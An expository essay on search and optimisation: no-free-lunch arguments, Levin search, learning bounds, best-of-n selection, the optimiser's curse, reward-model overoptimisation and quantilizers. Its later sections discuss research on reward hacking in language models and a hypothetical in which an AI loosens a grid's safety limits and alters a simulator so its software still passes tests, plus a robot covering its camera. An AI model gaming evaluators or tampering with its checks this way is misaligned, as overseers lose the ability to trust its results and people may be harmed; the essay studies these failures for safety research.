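Their example is a burglar who has eight tries at a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. There are 100,000 combinations, so the probability of success is 0.00008. If the burglar knows that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the probability rises to 0.00256. That is 32 times as high, so the knowledge provides 5 bits of information. If the burglar wrongly believes that all the digits are odd when they are all even, the search is certain to fail.

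More random tries also count as active information in their scheme, but doubling the number of tries adds only one bit while the chance of success is small. The burglar who knows that at most three of the 20 switches are up gains about 9.6 bits without any extra tries.

Dembski and Marks's principle of conservation of information says that an algorithm can't beat random search on average unless it uses information about the problem. In *The Search for a Search* (2010), they prove that the difficulty of finding a good search algorithm by searching among algorithms grows exponentially with the active information required.

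In a simple version of this argument, a search method picked at random from all possible searches has the same probability p of finding the target as a random guess. At most a fraction p/q of searches can then succeed with probability q or more, because otherwise the average would be higher than p. If the target makes up a millionth of the space, at most two searches in a million will find it at least half the time.

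### The argument against evolution

Dembski used the no-free-lunch theorem against the theory of evolution in a 2002 book. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, so there are around $10^{1,800,000,000}$ DNA sequences of up to that length. Häggström accepts that blind search would almost never find one that makes a complex animal. He roughly estimates that it would take between $10^{1000}$ and $10^{1,000,000,000}$ tries. Dembski argued that natural selection can't be expected to do better than blind search unless the fitness landscape, meaning the fitness of each sequence, happens to suit it. He took such a match as a sign of an intelligent designer.

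Arguments about tiny targets in huge spaces sometimes remind people of the creationist argument that living things are too improbable to have arisen by chance. Yudkowsky expected the comparison when he described optimisation in those terms in 2008. He answered that creationists are right that shaking a box of atoms would almost never produce a rabbit, but they leave out natural selection. Mutations happen by chance, but which ones survive does not depend only on chance, so useful ones accumulate over billions of years.

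Richard Dawkins illustrated this accumulation with a program in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The program starts from 28 random characters and tries to reach the line "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". With 26 letters and a space, there are about $10^{40}$ possible sequences. In each generation, the program makes copies with occasional random errors and keeps the copy most like the target. It reached the target in 43 generations on its first run. Dawkins warned that the example is misleading in that evolution has no distant target. The program works because each correct character improves the score whatever the others are, which is also why a burglar can open the lock with the display.

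Real fitness landscapes also have a good deal of structure. Häggström observes that changing one base pair in a healthy person's DNA will very probably produce another healthy person. If the landscape were random noise, that change would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and at the human mutation rate nobody would be alive. Working parts also tend to resemble one another. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, cites the proteins people use to see red and green, which are about 96% alike. A green one is extremely unlikely to arise from scratch but fairly easy to make from a red one. Gyges argues that the size of the landscape doesn't matter as long as it is smooth enough to climb.

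Giving every possible landscape equal weight is a bad assumption, even when nobody knows which is the real one, because it makes it impossible to learn anything about the landscape from experience. An earlier draft of Häggström's paper, *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), shows this with an example. Suppose biologists test 1,000 pairs of neighbouring sequences, with the pairs far apart from one another, and find that fitness is nearly equal within each pair but varies widely between pairs. Anyone would expect the next pair to have similar fitnesses too. But someone who gave every landscape equal weight would still expect them to differ as much as those of two sequences picked at random.

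### How much climbing helps

In *Fitness surfaces and searches*, Felsenstein and English (2015) answered the later argument about searches for a search. They pointed out that most of the searches Dembski and his colleagues count have nothing to do with fitness, and some tend to select worse candidates. Evolution isn't a random member of that collection, because organisms with higher fitness leave more offspring.

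Their example is an imaginary creature with 1,000 letters of DNA. In each generation it examines the 3,000 sequences that differ from its own by one letter and moves to the fittest of them if that one is fitter than its own. After one step, it is about 3,001 times as likely as a single random draw to have found the best sequence. In simulations English ran with each sequence's fitness set at random, the creature usually got stuck at a peak that was fitter than 99.98% of all sequences.

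The simulation is weaker evidence for climbing than it looks. The best of 5,000 random sequences would typically be about as good as the climb's result, and the creature examines 3,000 neighbours at every step. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that climbing on pure noise has no advantage over random draws with the same number of tries.

On a smooth landscape, the advantage is enormous. If each letter contributes separately to fitness, every step sets one more letter to its best value. The creature reaches the best of $4^{1000}$ sequences, a number with 603 digits, in at most 1,000 steps, examining at most three million neighbours. Felsenstein and English argue that physics makes real landscapes much smoother than noise, because parts that are far apart usually have only weak effects on each other. Two harmful mutations together are therefore usually worse than either alone.

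Winston Ewert, who has worked with Dembski and Marks, accepted part of this. In a passage quoted in *Game over for antievolutionary No Free Lunch argument* (2015), he agreed that weak long-range interactions should make the landscape somewhat smoother than chance would, and so provide some active information. Dembski still holds that natural selection only draws information from existing sources. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he presents conservation of information as a law of nature that limits what physical processes can build, much as the second law of thermodynamics does.

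Even on Dembski's view, natural selection can produce complex organisms if the fitness landscape is smooth. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (2009) describes the information as already present in the shape of the landscape, from which selection transfers it into the genes. The remaining dispute is why the world has such regularities. Häggström thinks this needs no special explanation, since similar causes have similar effects throughout nature. Dembski and Marks are right that a search succeeds only if it suits its problem, but their theorems don't show that anyone had to arrange this.

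### Levin's universal search

If a searcher doesn't know which method suits a problem, it can try all methods at once. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a way to do this for any problem whose solutions a program can check. Unlike the searchers in the no-free-lunch theorem, Levin's searcher can read a description of the problem and run programs on it.

Levin's universal search runs every possible program in parallel, but gives short programs more time. A program that is L bits long gets a share of $2^{-L}$ of the computing steps, so each extra bit halves its share. (The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total at or below one.) Whenever a program produces an answer, the verifier checks it. If some program of L bits would find and check an answer in t steps when running alone, the universal search will succeed within about

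$$2^L \times t$$

steps. It doesn't need to know in advance which program that is.

Suppose each program gets its own copy of a lock with 1,000 switches and a display. An exhaustive search would have to try about $10^{301}$ settings, but a short hill-climbing program could open the lock. If that program is 60 bits long, the universal search takes about $10^{18}$ times as long as the program alone. That factor is the same for a lock with a million switches, because the program doesn't need to be longer.

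The search time therefore grows exponentially with the length of the program that finds the answer, not with the length of the answer. Having infinitely many programs to try doesn't stop the search from working, because nearly all of them get almost no time. But the factor of $2^L$ makes the search impractical even for quite short programs. If the shortest good program is 100 bits long, a computer running a billion steps a second might need 40 trillion years, even if the program takes only one step.

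Prior knowledge reduces this factor sharply. If a library of useful routines lets the searcher express a 60-bit method in 20 bits, the factor falls from $10^{18}$ to about a million. The guarantee also depends on a reliable verifier, which is often missing for plans in the real world.

### The evidence needed to pick a hypothesis

A scientist choosing among hypotheses can rule out many with one observation. Identifying one of $2^b$ equally likely hypotheses with certainty takes at least $b$ yes-or-no observations, or $b$ bits of evidence. A set of $2^{1000}$ hypotheses is far too large to list, but 1,000 well-chosen yes-or-no questions could be enough to find the right one.

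Most observations provide much less than one bit. On the silent lock with 20 switches, the burglar is nearly certain that the next setting will fail, so trying it provides on average about 0.00002 bits of the 20 needed.

A Bayesian can also measure evidence in bits, without ruling out any hypothesis. One bit of evidence for a hypothesis doubles its odds. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of about one in a million, 20 bits bring it to roughly even odds, and another seven bring it above 99%. An observation that is equally likely under every hypothesis provides no evidence for any of them, however many bits it takes to record.

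### Learning from examples

In practice, a learner may be satisfied with a hypothesis that is nearly always right. Suppose each hypothesis is a rule for labelling examples, such as marking emails as spam. The learner looks at m examples with correct labels and picks a rule that fits them all. A standard result in learning theory gives the number of examples that is enough:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

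Here |H| is the number of hypotheses, ε is the error rate the learner will accept, and δ is the probability of ending up with a hypothesis whose error rate is higher than ε. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced this framework in 1984. It assumes that one of the hypotheses is completely right, and that the examples are independent and of the same kind as those the learner will meet later.

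The proof starts with a single rule whose error rate is above ε. It fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is below $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this bound to be at most δ and solving for m gives the formula.

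With $2^{1000}$ hypotheses and ε and δ both at 0.01, the numerator is 693.1 + 4.6, so about 69,800 examples are enough. Squaring the number of hypotheses to $2^{2000}$ raises this to about 139,100. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about 69 examples. The growth is this slow because each example tests all the hypotheses at once, whereas a burglar has to test the silent lock's settings one by one.

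If the smaller set of hypotheses already contains a good rule, the learner still needs more examples with the larger set, to avoid being misled by a rule that fits by luck. The larger set helps only if it contains a better rule. The formula leaves out the computation needed to find a rule that fits the examples. No computer could check $2^{1000}$ rules one by one, and for some kinds of rule, finding one that fits is computationally hard.

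### Favouring simple hypotheses

A learner can reduce the number of examples it needs by favouring some hypotheses from the start. Suppose it gives each rule h a prior probability P(h). In the proof, the learner can divide the permitted risk δ among the rules in proportion to these probabilities. The number of examples needed before it can trust a rule that fits them all becomes

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/P(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

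A simplicity prior might assign a probability of $2^{-L}$ to a rule whose shortest description is L bits long. With the same values of ε and δ as before, a 50-bit rule then needs about 3,900 examples and a 10,000-bit rule about 694,000. The set of hypotheses can be infinite, because the number of examples needed depends on the length of the rule rather than the number of alternatives.

A prior can't reduce the number of examples needed for every rule, because the probabilities can't add up to more than one. At most $2^{50}$ rules can have a probability of $2^{-50}$ or more. The learner needs fewer examples if the truth is simple in its language, but otherwise it may need more than if it treated all the rules equally.

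In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff extended this idea to every program that could produce the learner's observations. His method, Solomonoff induction, gives a program of L bits a weight of $2^{-L}$. Like Bostrom's perfect Bayesian agent, it drops the programs that each observation contradicts, then predicts the next observation from a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces an endless sequence of zeros and ones, and Solomonoff induction guesses each digit before seeing it. The method will make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Whenever the vote is wrong, the programs that guessed wrong are ruled out, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than one, so after 1,001 mistakes it would be below $2^{-1000}$. That is impossible, because the true program has a weight of $2^{-1000}$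 and is never ruled out.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some programs run for a very long time without producing the next digit, and there is no general way to tell whether they ever will. A real learner can consider only some of the possible programs, so it still has to search for good ones. The theorem shows how much a learner with unlimited computing power could learn from its data, but not how much a real one will.

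### A simple problem can still be hard to search

Everitt and colleagues asked whether a simplicity prior would also solve the problem of search. They assumed that a random program, rather than random noise, generates the scores. Solomonoff's weights then apply to scorings, and simple ones become much more likely. They proved that some search algorithms do better than others under this assumption, as long as the search space is large enough.

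However, they also proved that the advantage is limited, because the expected number of tries needed to find the highest score still grows in proportion to the size of the search space, even for a searcher with unlimited computing power. The reason is that some simple scorings are very hard to search. A description of a silent lock with 20 switches needs only the statement "a single setting opens it" and the 20 bits that specify the setting. An arbitrary list of zeros and ones for the same settings would typically take about a million bits. The prior therefore gives a fair amount of weight to silent locks, which no searcher can open quickly.

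Everitt and colleagues warn against reading this result too pessimistically, because the proportion of the space that a searcher must examine could be tiny. For an algorithm with a 100-bit description, the guaranteed minimum is only of the order of $2^{-100}$ of the space, so algorithms could still differ enormously in practice.

The difference between predicting the world and finding plans that work in it matters for arguments about superintelligence. If the world follows simple laws, an ideal learner will soon predict it well. But a machine with an excellent theory of some part of the world might still have to run a great many experiments to find a plan or design that works there, as in the example of the silent lock.

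### Physics from three frames of video

In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky made a well-known claim about how far a superintelligence could get with very little data. Most of the post is a story about an Earth whose people are much more intelligent than real ones. They receive pictures from another universe, years apart, and large numbers of people study each picture. They work out the senders' physics after only a few pictures, and eventually outwit the senders, who think far more slowly.

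Yudkowsky then claims that an ideal Bayesian superintelligence watching through a webcam would come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a serious hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. He adds that it might guess general relativity from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

Counting bits doesn't refute the claim. A 640 × 480 frame with 24 bits of colour per pixel contains about 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain about 22 million. If every bit were useful, they would be enough to single out one hypothesis among $2^{22,000,000}$. A program for the basic laws of physics would probably be far shorter than 22 million bits.

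The more serious objection is that the frames are almost useless for telling theories of gravity apart. At 30 frames a second, the first and third frames are a fifteenth of a second apart, and an apple dropped at the first would fall about 2.2 centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newton's theory are typically less than one part in a billion. Over this fall, the difference is less than the width of an atom, while a pixel might cover a millimetre, so both theories predict the same three pictures.

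Pictures of a falling apple can't even establish Newton's law of gravity. Under that law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, but over the 2.2 centimetres the apple falls, it changes by only about seven parts in a billion. A constant downward pull would explain the pictures just as well, as would a video game programmed to make apples fall that way. The physicist titotal similarly argued in a 2023 essay that a superintelligence could not deduce general relativity from images like these.

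Yudkowsky can reply that he said only that the machine would consider general relativity. That is true of Solomonoff induction but not very informative, because Solomonoff induction gives some weight to every computable theory before the first frame arrives. A real machine would have to find the theory. If specifying it took 1,000 bits and the machine tried programs in order of length, the machine would never reach it. A machine that started with a lot of geometry and physics could express the theory much more briefly, and might well find it.

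Einstein is an example of what such knowledge can do. He published general relativity in 1915 using geometry that mathematicians had developed decades earlier, and he needed very little new data. This supports Yudkowsky's broader point that a better thinker can get more out of the same observations. But Einstein could draw on centuries of measurements, including the slow drift of Mercury's orbit. Newton's theory left only 43 seconds of arc per century of that drift unexplained, or about an eightieth of a degree. A superintelligence might realise that planetary orbits would help it choose between the theories, but it couldn't measure those orbits from three pictures of an apple.

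## Choosing the best of many candidates when the evaluator can err

A searcher who knows nothing about the structure of a space can still draw candidates at random and keep the one with the highest score. AI developers call this best-of-n, where n is the number of candidates, and often use it to choose among a language model's answers. The method is simple enough that one can calculate how much extra candidates improve the result and how much the evaluator's mistakes worsen it.

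### How slowly the best improves

Only about one random candidate in n is as good as the best of n. Choosing the best of n therefore provides about $\log_2 n$ bits of optimisation power, which is about 10 bits for the best of 1,000 and 20 for the best of a million.

How much each bit of selection improves quality depends on how quality is distributed among the candidates. If the distribution is normal, the best of 10 candidates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.51 above, the best of 1,000 is 3.24 above, and the best of a million is 4.86 above. For large numbers of candidates $n$, this average gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to a million therefore raises the average gain by only about half.

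As with any random search, a larger space with the same spread of quality makes no difference to these figures.

Returns diminish more slowly if exceptional candidates are less rare than the bell curve implies. Suppose candidates become ten times as rare each time their value doubles. Then examining ten times as many candidates will typically double the value of the best one.

### Selecting embryos

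Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, applied this arithmetic to in vitro fertilisation, where a clinic could test the genes of several embryos and implant the one with the highest predicted intelligence. They assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

| Embryos to choose from | Average gain in IQ points |
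|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 |

The first ten embryos provide a gain of 11.5 points, and the next 990 add only 12.8.

A weaker genetic test gives predictions that are closer together, so the gain from selection is smaller. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts the upper limit on the gain from choosing the best of ten embryos at 9 points, if the test explains a third of the variation in intelligence scores. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives 6 points for a less accurate test.

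Repeated selection can achieve far more than a single round. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would turn cells from the chosen embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them to make new embryos, and select again. Ten rounds of ten embryos would use 100 embryos. If each round added 11.5 IQ points, the total gain would be 115 points, compared with 18.8 from choosing once among 100. Assuming a normal distribution, gaining 115 points in a single round would take about $10^{53}$ embryos.

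Repeated rounds avoid the diminishing returns because the new candidates vary around the last winners, not the original average. Natural selection and hill-climbing achieve so much with so few candidates in the same way. This only works if good parents tend to have good offspring, which is a kind of structure. Real gains would be smaller than 115 points, since selection gradually uses up the genetic differences it acts on. A test developed on people alive today might also be less accurate for embryos unlike any of them. According to the wiki page *Iterated embryo selection*, the main technical obstacle is making eggs and sperm from stem cells.

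### How far best-of-n moves from the base distribution

Researchers often measure selection by how much it changes the probabilities of a model's answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, the usual formula is

$$D = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The result is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. To derive the formula, let u be the share of possible answers that score lower than a given one. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its probability density is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\ln(nu^{n-1})$ over this density, which is $\ln n$ plus n − 1 times the average of $\ln u$. The average of $\ln u$ is −1/n, so the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. For the best of 1,000, this is about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits.

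Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence can't exceed one bit, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n draws, which requires n² times the probability of the most likely answer to be far below one. A very small space therefore limits how much best-of-n can do, but making the space larger adds nothing once repeats are rare.

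A theorem in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that if quality is normally distributed, no selection method that diverges from the original distribution by D nats can gain more than $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations on average. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates has a divergence of 5.9 nats, for which the limit is 3.44. It already gains 3.24, so a cleverer method with the same divergence could add at most 0.2 standard deviations.

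### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the evaluator errs, so that each candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error. If true values and errors are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates then has an average score of about $3.24 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 4.58$, but an average true value of only about 2.29.

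The candidate owes half of its score to luck because errors vary as much as true values do. More generally, when both have a mean of 0, the expected true value of a candidate with score s is

$$s \times \frac{\text{variance of true values}}{\text{variance of true values} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and an analyst estimates each with an error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of the paper's other simulation results but kept the finding that the disappointment shrinks as the true values get further apart.

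Smith and Winkler propose correcting for this by using Bayesian methods to adjust the estimates before choosing. When all the errors are equally large, the adjustment lowers expectations without changing the choice. It can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose that true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Option A scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 2, while option B scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1. The adjusted estimates are 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 for A and 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for B, so B is the better choice. The method requires knowing how large the errors are, which is hardest for candidates unlike anything people have checked before.

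In the example with normal errors, searching a million candidates instead of 1,000 finds a better one, even though its score overstates its true value by more. The best-scoring of the million scores about 6.87 and is truly worth 3.44. The optimiser's curse is sometimes mistaken for an argument that more search is harmful, but in this example more search improves the choice.

### When more search makes the result worse

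The result can get worse if a few candidates have enormous errors. Suppose that the evaluator scores most candidates exactly right, but one in 10,000 exploits a bug that adds a huge bonus to its score. Neither the presence nor the size of the bonus is related to true value. If any of the n candidates exploits a bug, the one with the largest bonus wins, and its true value is on average no better than a random candidate's.

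| Candidates examined | Chance that the winner exploits a bug | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.54 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.48 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.42 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The searcher does best with roughly 1,000 candidates. With 100,000, all the gain is gone, although the winner's score is higher than ever.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than an exponential curve falls. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the candidates with the very highest scores are on average no better than unselected ones, because such scores nearly always come from an extreme error rather than from a good candidate with a moderate error. If the errors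 are independent and have a light enough tail, as normal errors do, and true value has no upper limit, more selection raises the average true value without limit.

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Developers often try to avoid this problem by penalising divergence from the original model. Kwa and colleagues showed that this may not help when rewards have a heavy tail. A model could very rarely produce an answer with an enormous reward and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward would be very high and its divergence tiny, but its answers would be hardly any better.

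They also tested two reward models, which are neural networks trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed. To reach further into the tail, they used the reward model's gradients to search for high-scoring text, and found text with a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the baseline language model would have produced that text with a probability of about $10^{-582}$, so best-of-n would never have found it. This is mildly reassuring about those models, but it doesn't establish that their errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues thought the errors probably weren't.

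### Experiments on learned reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores, the gold reward, as the truth. They used this model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. Finally, they chose answers by their proxy scores and recorded how the gold reward changed.

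The gold reward rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n, it closely followed the curve

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the divergence and R is the gain in gold reward. The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. That is 60 times as many answers, but d only rises from about 2.4 to 3.2. Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold rewards.

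Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because with such errors more selection would always help. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may score longer answers higher because longer answers were better in its training examples. Strong selection then favours answers so long that the extra length no longer improves them.

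They also used reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to produce answers with higher scores. The gold reward again rose and then fell, but at larger divergences and with a higher peak. They concluded that divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods, because a model can change in many ways unrelated to the reward.

A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised about as much as one with 1.2 billion. Two sizes are only weak evidence that more capable systems don't exploit evaluators more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites other research in which more capable agents often obtained higher proxy rewards and lower true rewards than less capable ones. The experiment also treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it can't detect answers that would fool people too.

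Later research found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning still fits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

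Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the true reward from best-of-n changes direction at most once as n increases. They call this theorem the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it also allows the true reward to keep rising forever. A developer who can check the true quality of some answers can use the theorem to find the best n. They also tested a softer rule, which picks one of the n answers at random but favours those with higher scores. In an artificial test where the proxy's scores were wrong only for the 5% of answers it scored highest, the softer rule gave around 10% more true reward than best-of-n from about n = 50.

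*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs problems in which best-of-n falls short of the ideal by an amount that grows with the square root of n and in proportion to the reward model's error. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that filter out unsafe answers and then choose the highest-scoring one that remains. If one in 1,000 of the answers that pass the filter is harmful, and harmful answers score higher than safe ones, the best of 1,000 answers that pass will be harmful 63% of the time.

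Aouad and colleagues asked how much the evaluator's training data limits the gain from selection. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they chose among as many as 8,192 answers. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of $\ln M$, where M is the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their theory, the gain is proportional to

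$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M, D)}$$

so once D exceeds $\ln M$, extra selection gains nothing unless the evaluator also gets more data. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. More data for the evaluator therefore runs into diminishing returns much like those from more candidates.

An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary examples is also a poor guide to how well it works when candidates are optimised against it. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But the judges that answered immediately produced better writers in seven of eight comparisons when used to train other models to write stories.

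In one experiment, a writer trained by a reasoning judge reached a quality rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while a writer trained by an immediate judge peaked at 961. The ratings came from a larger judge that was trained on Reddit votes and also answered immediately, so it may have shared some preferences with the immediate judges. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the worse result.

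### Optima the designers did not foresee

The same problem underlies Bostrom's worry that a search may return a solution nobody intended. Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI alignment, called such a solution an "unforeseen maximum". In its standard example, programmers tell an AI to produce smiles, expecting it to make people happy, but it covers the planet with microscopic smiling faces.

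Arbital's *Edge instantiation* describes a special case, in which the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme edge of the search space and looks very unnatural to people. Optimal solutions often lie at such edges. For example, if a factory's profit rises in proportion to the output of each product, the most profitable plan pushes at least some products to the limit of what the factory can make. The article reports Yudkowsky's hypothesis that many proposed patches would not solve the whole problem.

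An unforeseen maximum can occur even in a small search space. Suppose a cleaning robot scores its plans by how little dirt its camera will see. If it can only vacuum or do nothing, the best-scoring plan cleans the room. If it can also cover the camera, that plan may score best and leave the room dirty. The third option causes trouble because the evaluator overrates it, though designers are less likely to think of such an option in advance when the space is large.

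Whether the robot finds the option depends on how it searches. In most of the reward-model experiments, every candidate came from a language model that imitates human writing. Drawing more candidates from that model is much less drastic than searching all possible strings of text, most of which are unlike anything the evaluator saw in training. The experiments are therefore good evidence that moderate selection can exploit an imperfect evaluator, but they don't show what the highest-scoring of all possible plans would look like.

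*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* tries to prove that very capable optimisers would be dangerous. In one imagined example, an AI maintains software for an electricity grid and earns rewards for preventing outages and passing safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an objective safe enough for an extremely capable agent must contain a huge amount of information about what its designers want. An agent under weaker optimisation pressure can do some good with an objective that contains much less information.

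The proof assumes that the value of one outcome is no evidence about the value of any other, as on the silent lock. The paper relaxes this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but the value of one group is still no evidence about the value of another. Human preferences have far more structure. Someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike another that happens elsewhere for a different reason, so an AI that has learned a lot about people could judge many outcomes nobody had described to it. I think the theorem explains well why a list of forbidden outcomes won't be enough, but it doesn't show that learning a safe objective is impractical.

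### Do real agents grade every plan?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to modelling an agent as grading all possible plans and picking the one with the highest grade. Such an agent would seek high grades whether or not they were accurate. If the grader is supposed to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce, the top plan may be one that causes it to predict an absurdly high number. Turner thinks this problem is a good reason not to build AI that way, but that the model poorly describes how agents with values work.

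People consider only a few plans, and their values affect which plans they think of. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans because their interests have led them to learn different things, not because they grade the same list differently. Turner also argues that an agent that wants diamonds and understands its own thinking would try to avoid plans that fool its judgement, because it wants actual diamonds rather than high estimates of how many there are. On this view, an agent can have imperfect values without constantly searching for plans that exploit their worst flaws.

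One reply is that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because we still have to explain where those plans came from. Picking the best of three random plans provides only about 1.6 bits of selection, far too little to find a working plan for a difficult task. A capable agent must therefore do most of its selection while generating plans. If it has learned subtly wrong values, it may generate excellent plans for the wrong goal without tricking any evaluator. Another reply is that some tasks have no human examples to imitate and no easy way to practise. An AI may then have to search for plans that score well according to a learned model of what people want, which brings back the original problem.

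Turner is right that an argument about the highest-scoring plan in an enormous space doesn't apply to an agent that never looks for that plan, but an agent can exploit an evaluator without finding the maximum. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward fell even though the search considered at most 60,000 answers to a question. If we accept Turner's objection, the risk depends on how the agent generates its plans, and so on what training has taught it, rather than on the size of the space.

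### Quantilizers

If strong selection is dangerous, one response is to limit it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by how good it expects them to be, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%, instead of taking the best.

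This puts an upper limit on the risk, because an action with probability p under the base distribution has probability at most p/q under the quantilizer. With q at 1%, a disastrous action is at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, even if the evaluator ranks it first.

In the example with bugs, someone who draws 100,000 candidates and takes the one with the highest score almost always gets one that exploits a bug. A quantilizer would pick at random from the top 1%, or 1,000 candidates, of which only about ten exploit a bug. Its choice would have an average true value of about 2.6, and drawing more candidates would not lower that average.

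Best-of-n can only return a candidate it has drawn, so it makes any candidate at most n times as likely as under the base distribution. Choosing the best of 100 draws therefore has the same limit as a quantilizer with q at 1%. A search that builds high-scoring candidates step by step has no such limit, and may return something the base distribution would almost never produce.

The guarantee helps only if disasters are rare enough under the base distribution. If people would cause a disaster once in 1,000 tries, making it 100 times as likely could mean one in every 10 tries, which is unacceptable. A quantilizer is also very unlikely to do things that people would almost never do, such as carry out a plan that would occur to one person in a trillion, unless q is so small that the guarantee becomes almost useless. The guarantee also weakens over long plans if the agent selects separately at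 each step. With ten steps and q at 1%, a particular sequence of actions could become $100^{10}$, or $10^{20}$, times as likely as under the base distribution.

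## Controlled comparisons of wider search and better judgement

A searcher can get better results by examining more candidates or by judging them more accurately. Developers usually improve both at once, so the success of a new system rarely shows which change mattered. To find out, researchers vary one and hold the other fixed. They have done this most often with board games, where the rules are exact and strength is easy to measure, and more recently with language models.

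Playing strength is usually expressed in Elo points. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% in a match, counting a draw as half a win. The expected score rises to about 76% with a 200-point lead and about 91% with a 400-point lead. Ratings are comparable only within one group of opponents.

### Positions per second and playing strength

Deep Blue examined up to 200 million chess positions a second when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Twenty years later, Stockfish examined about 70 million a second and played far better. Both programs used alpha-beta search and human-designed evaluators. DeepMind's AlphaZero examined 80,000 a second, but its evaluator was a neural network that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself.

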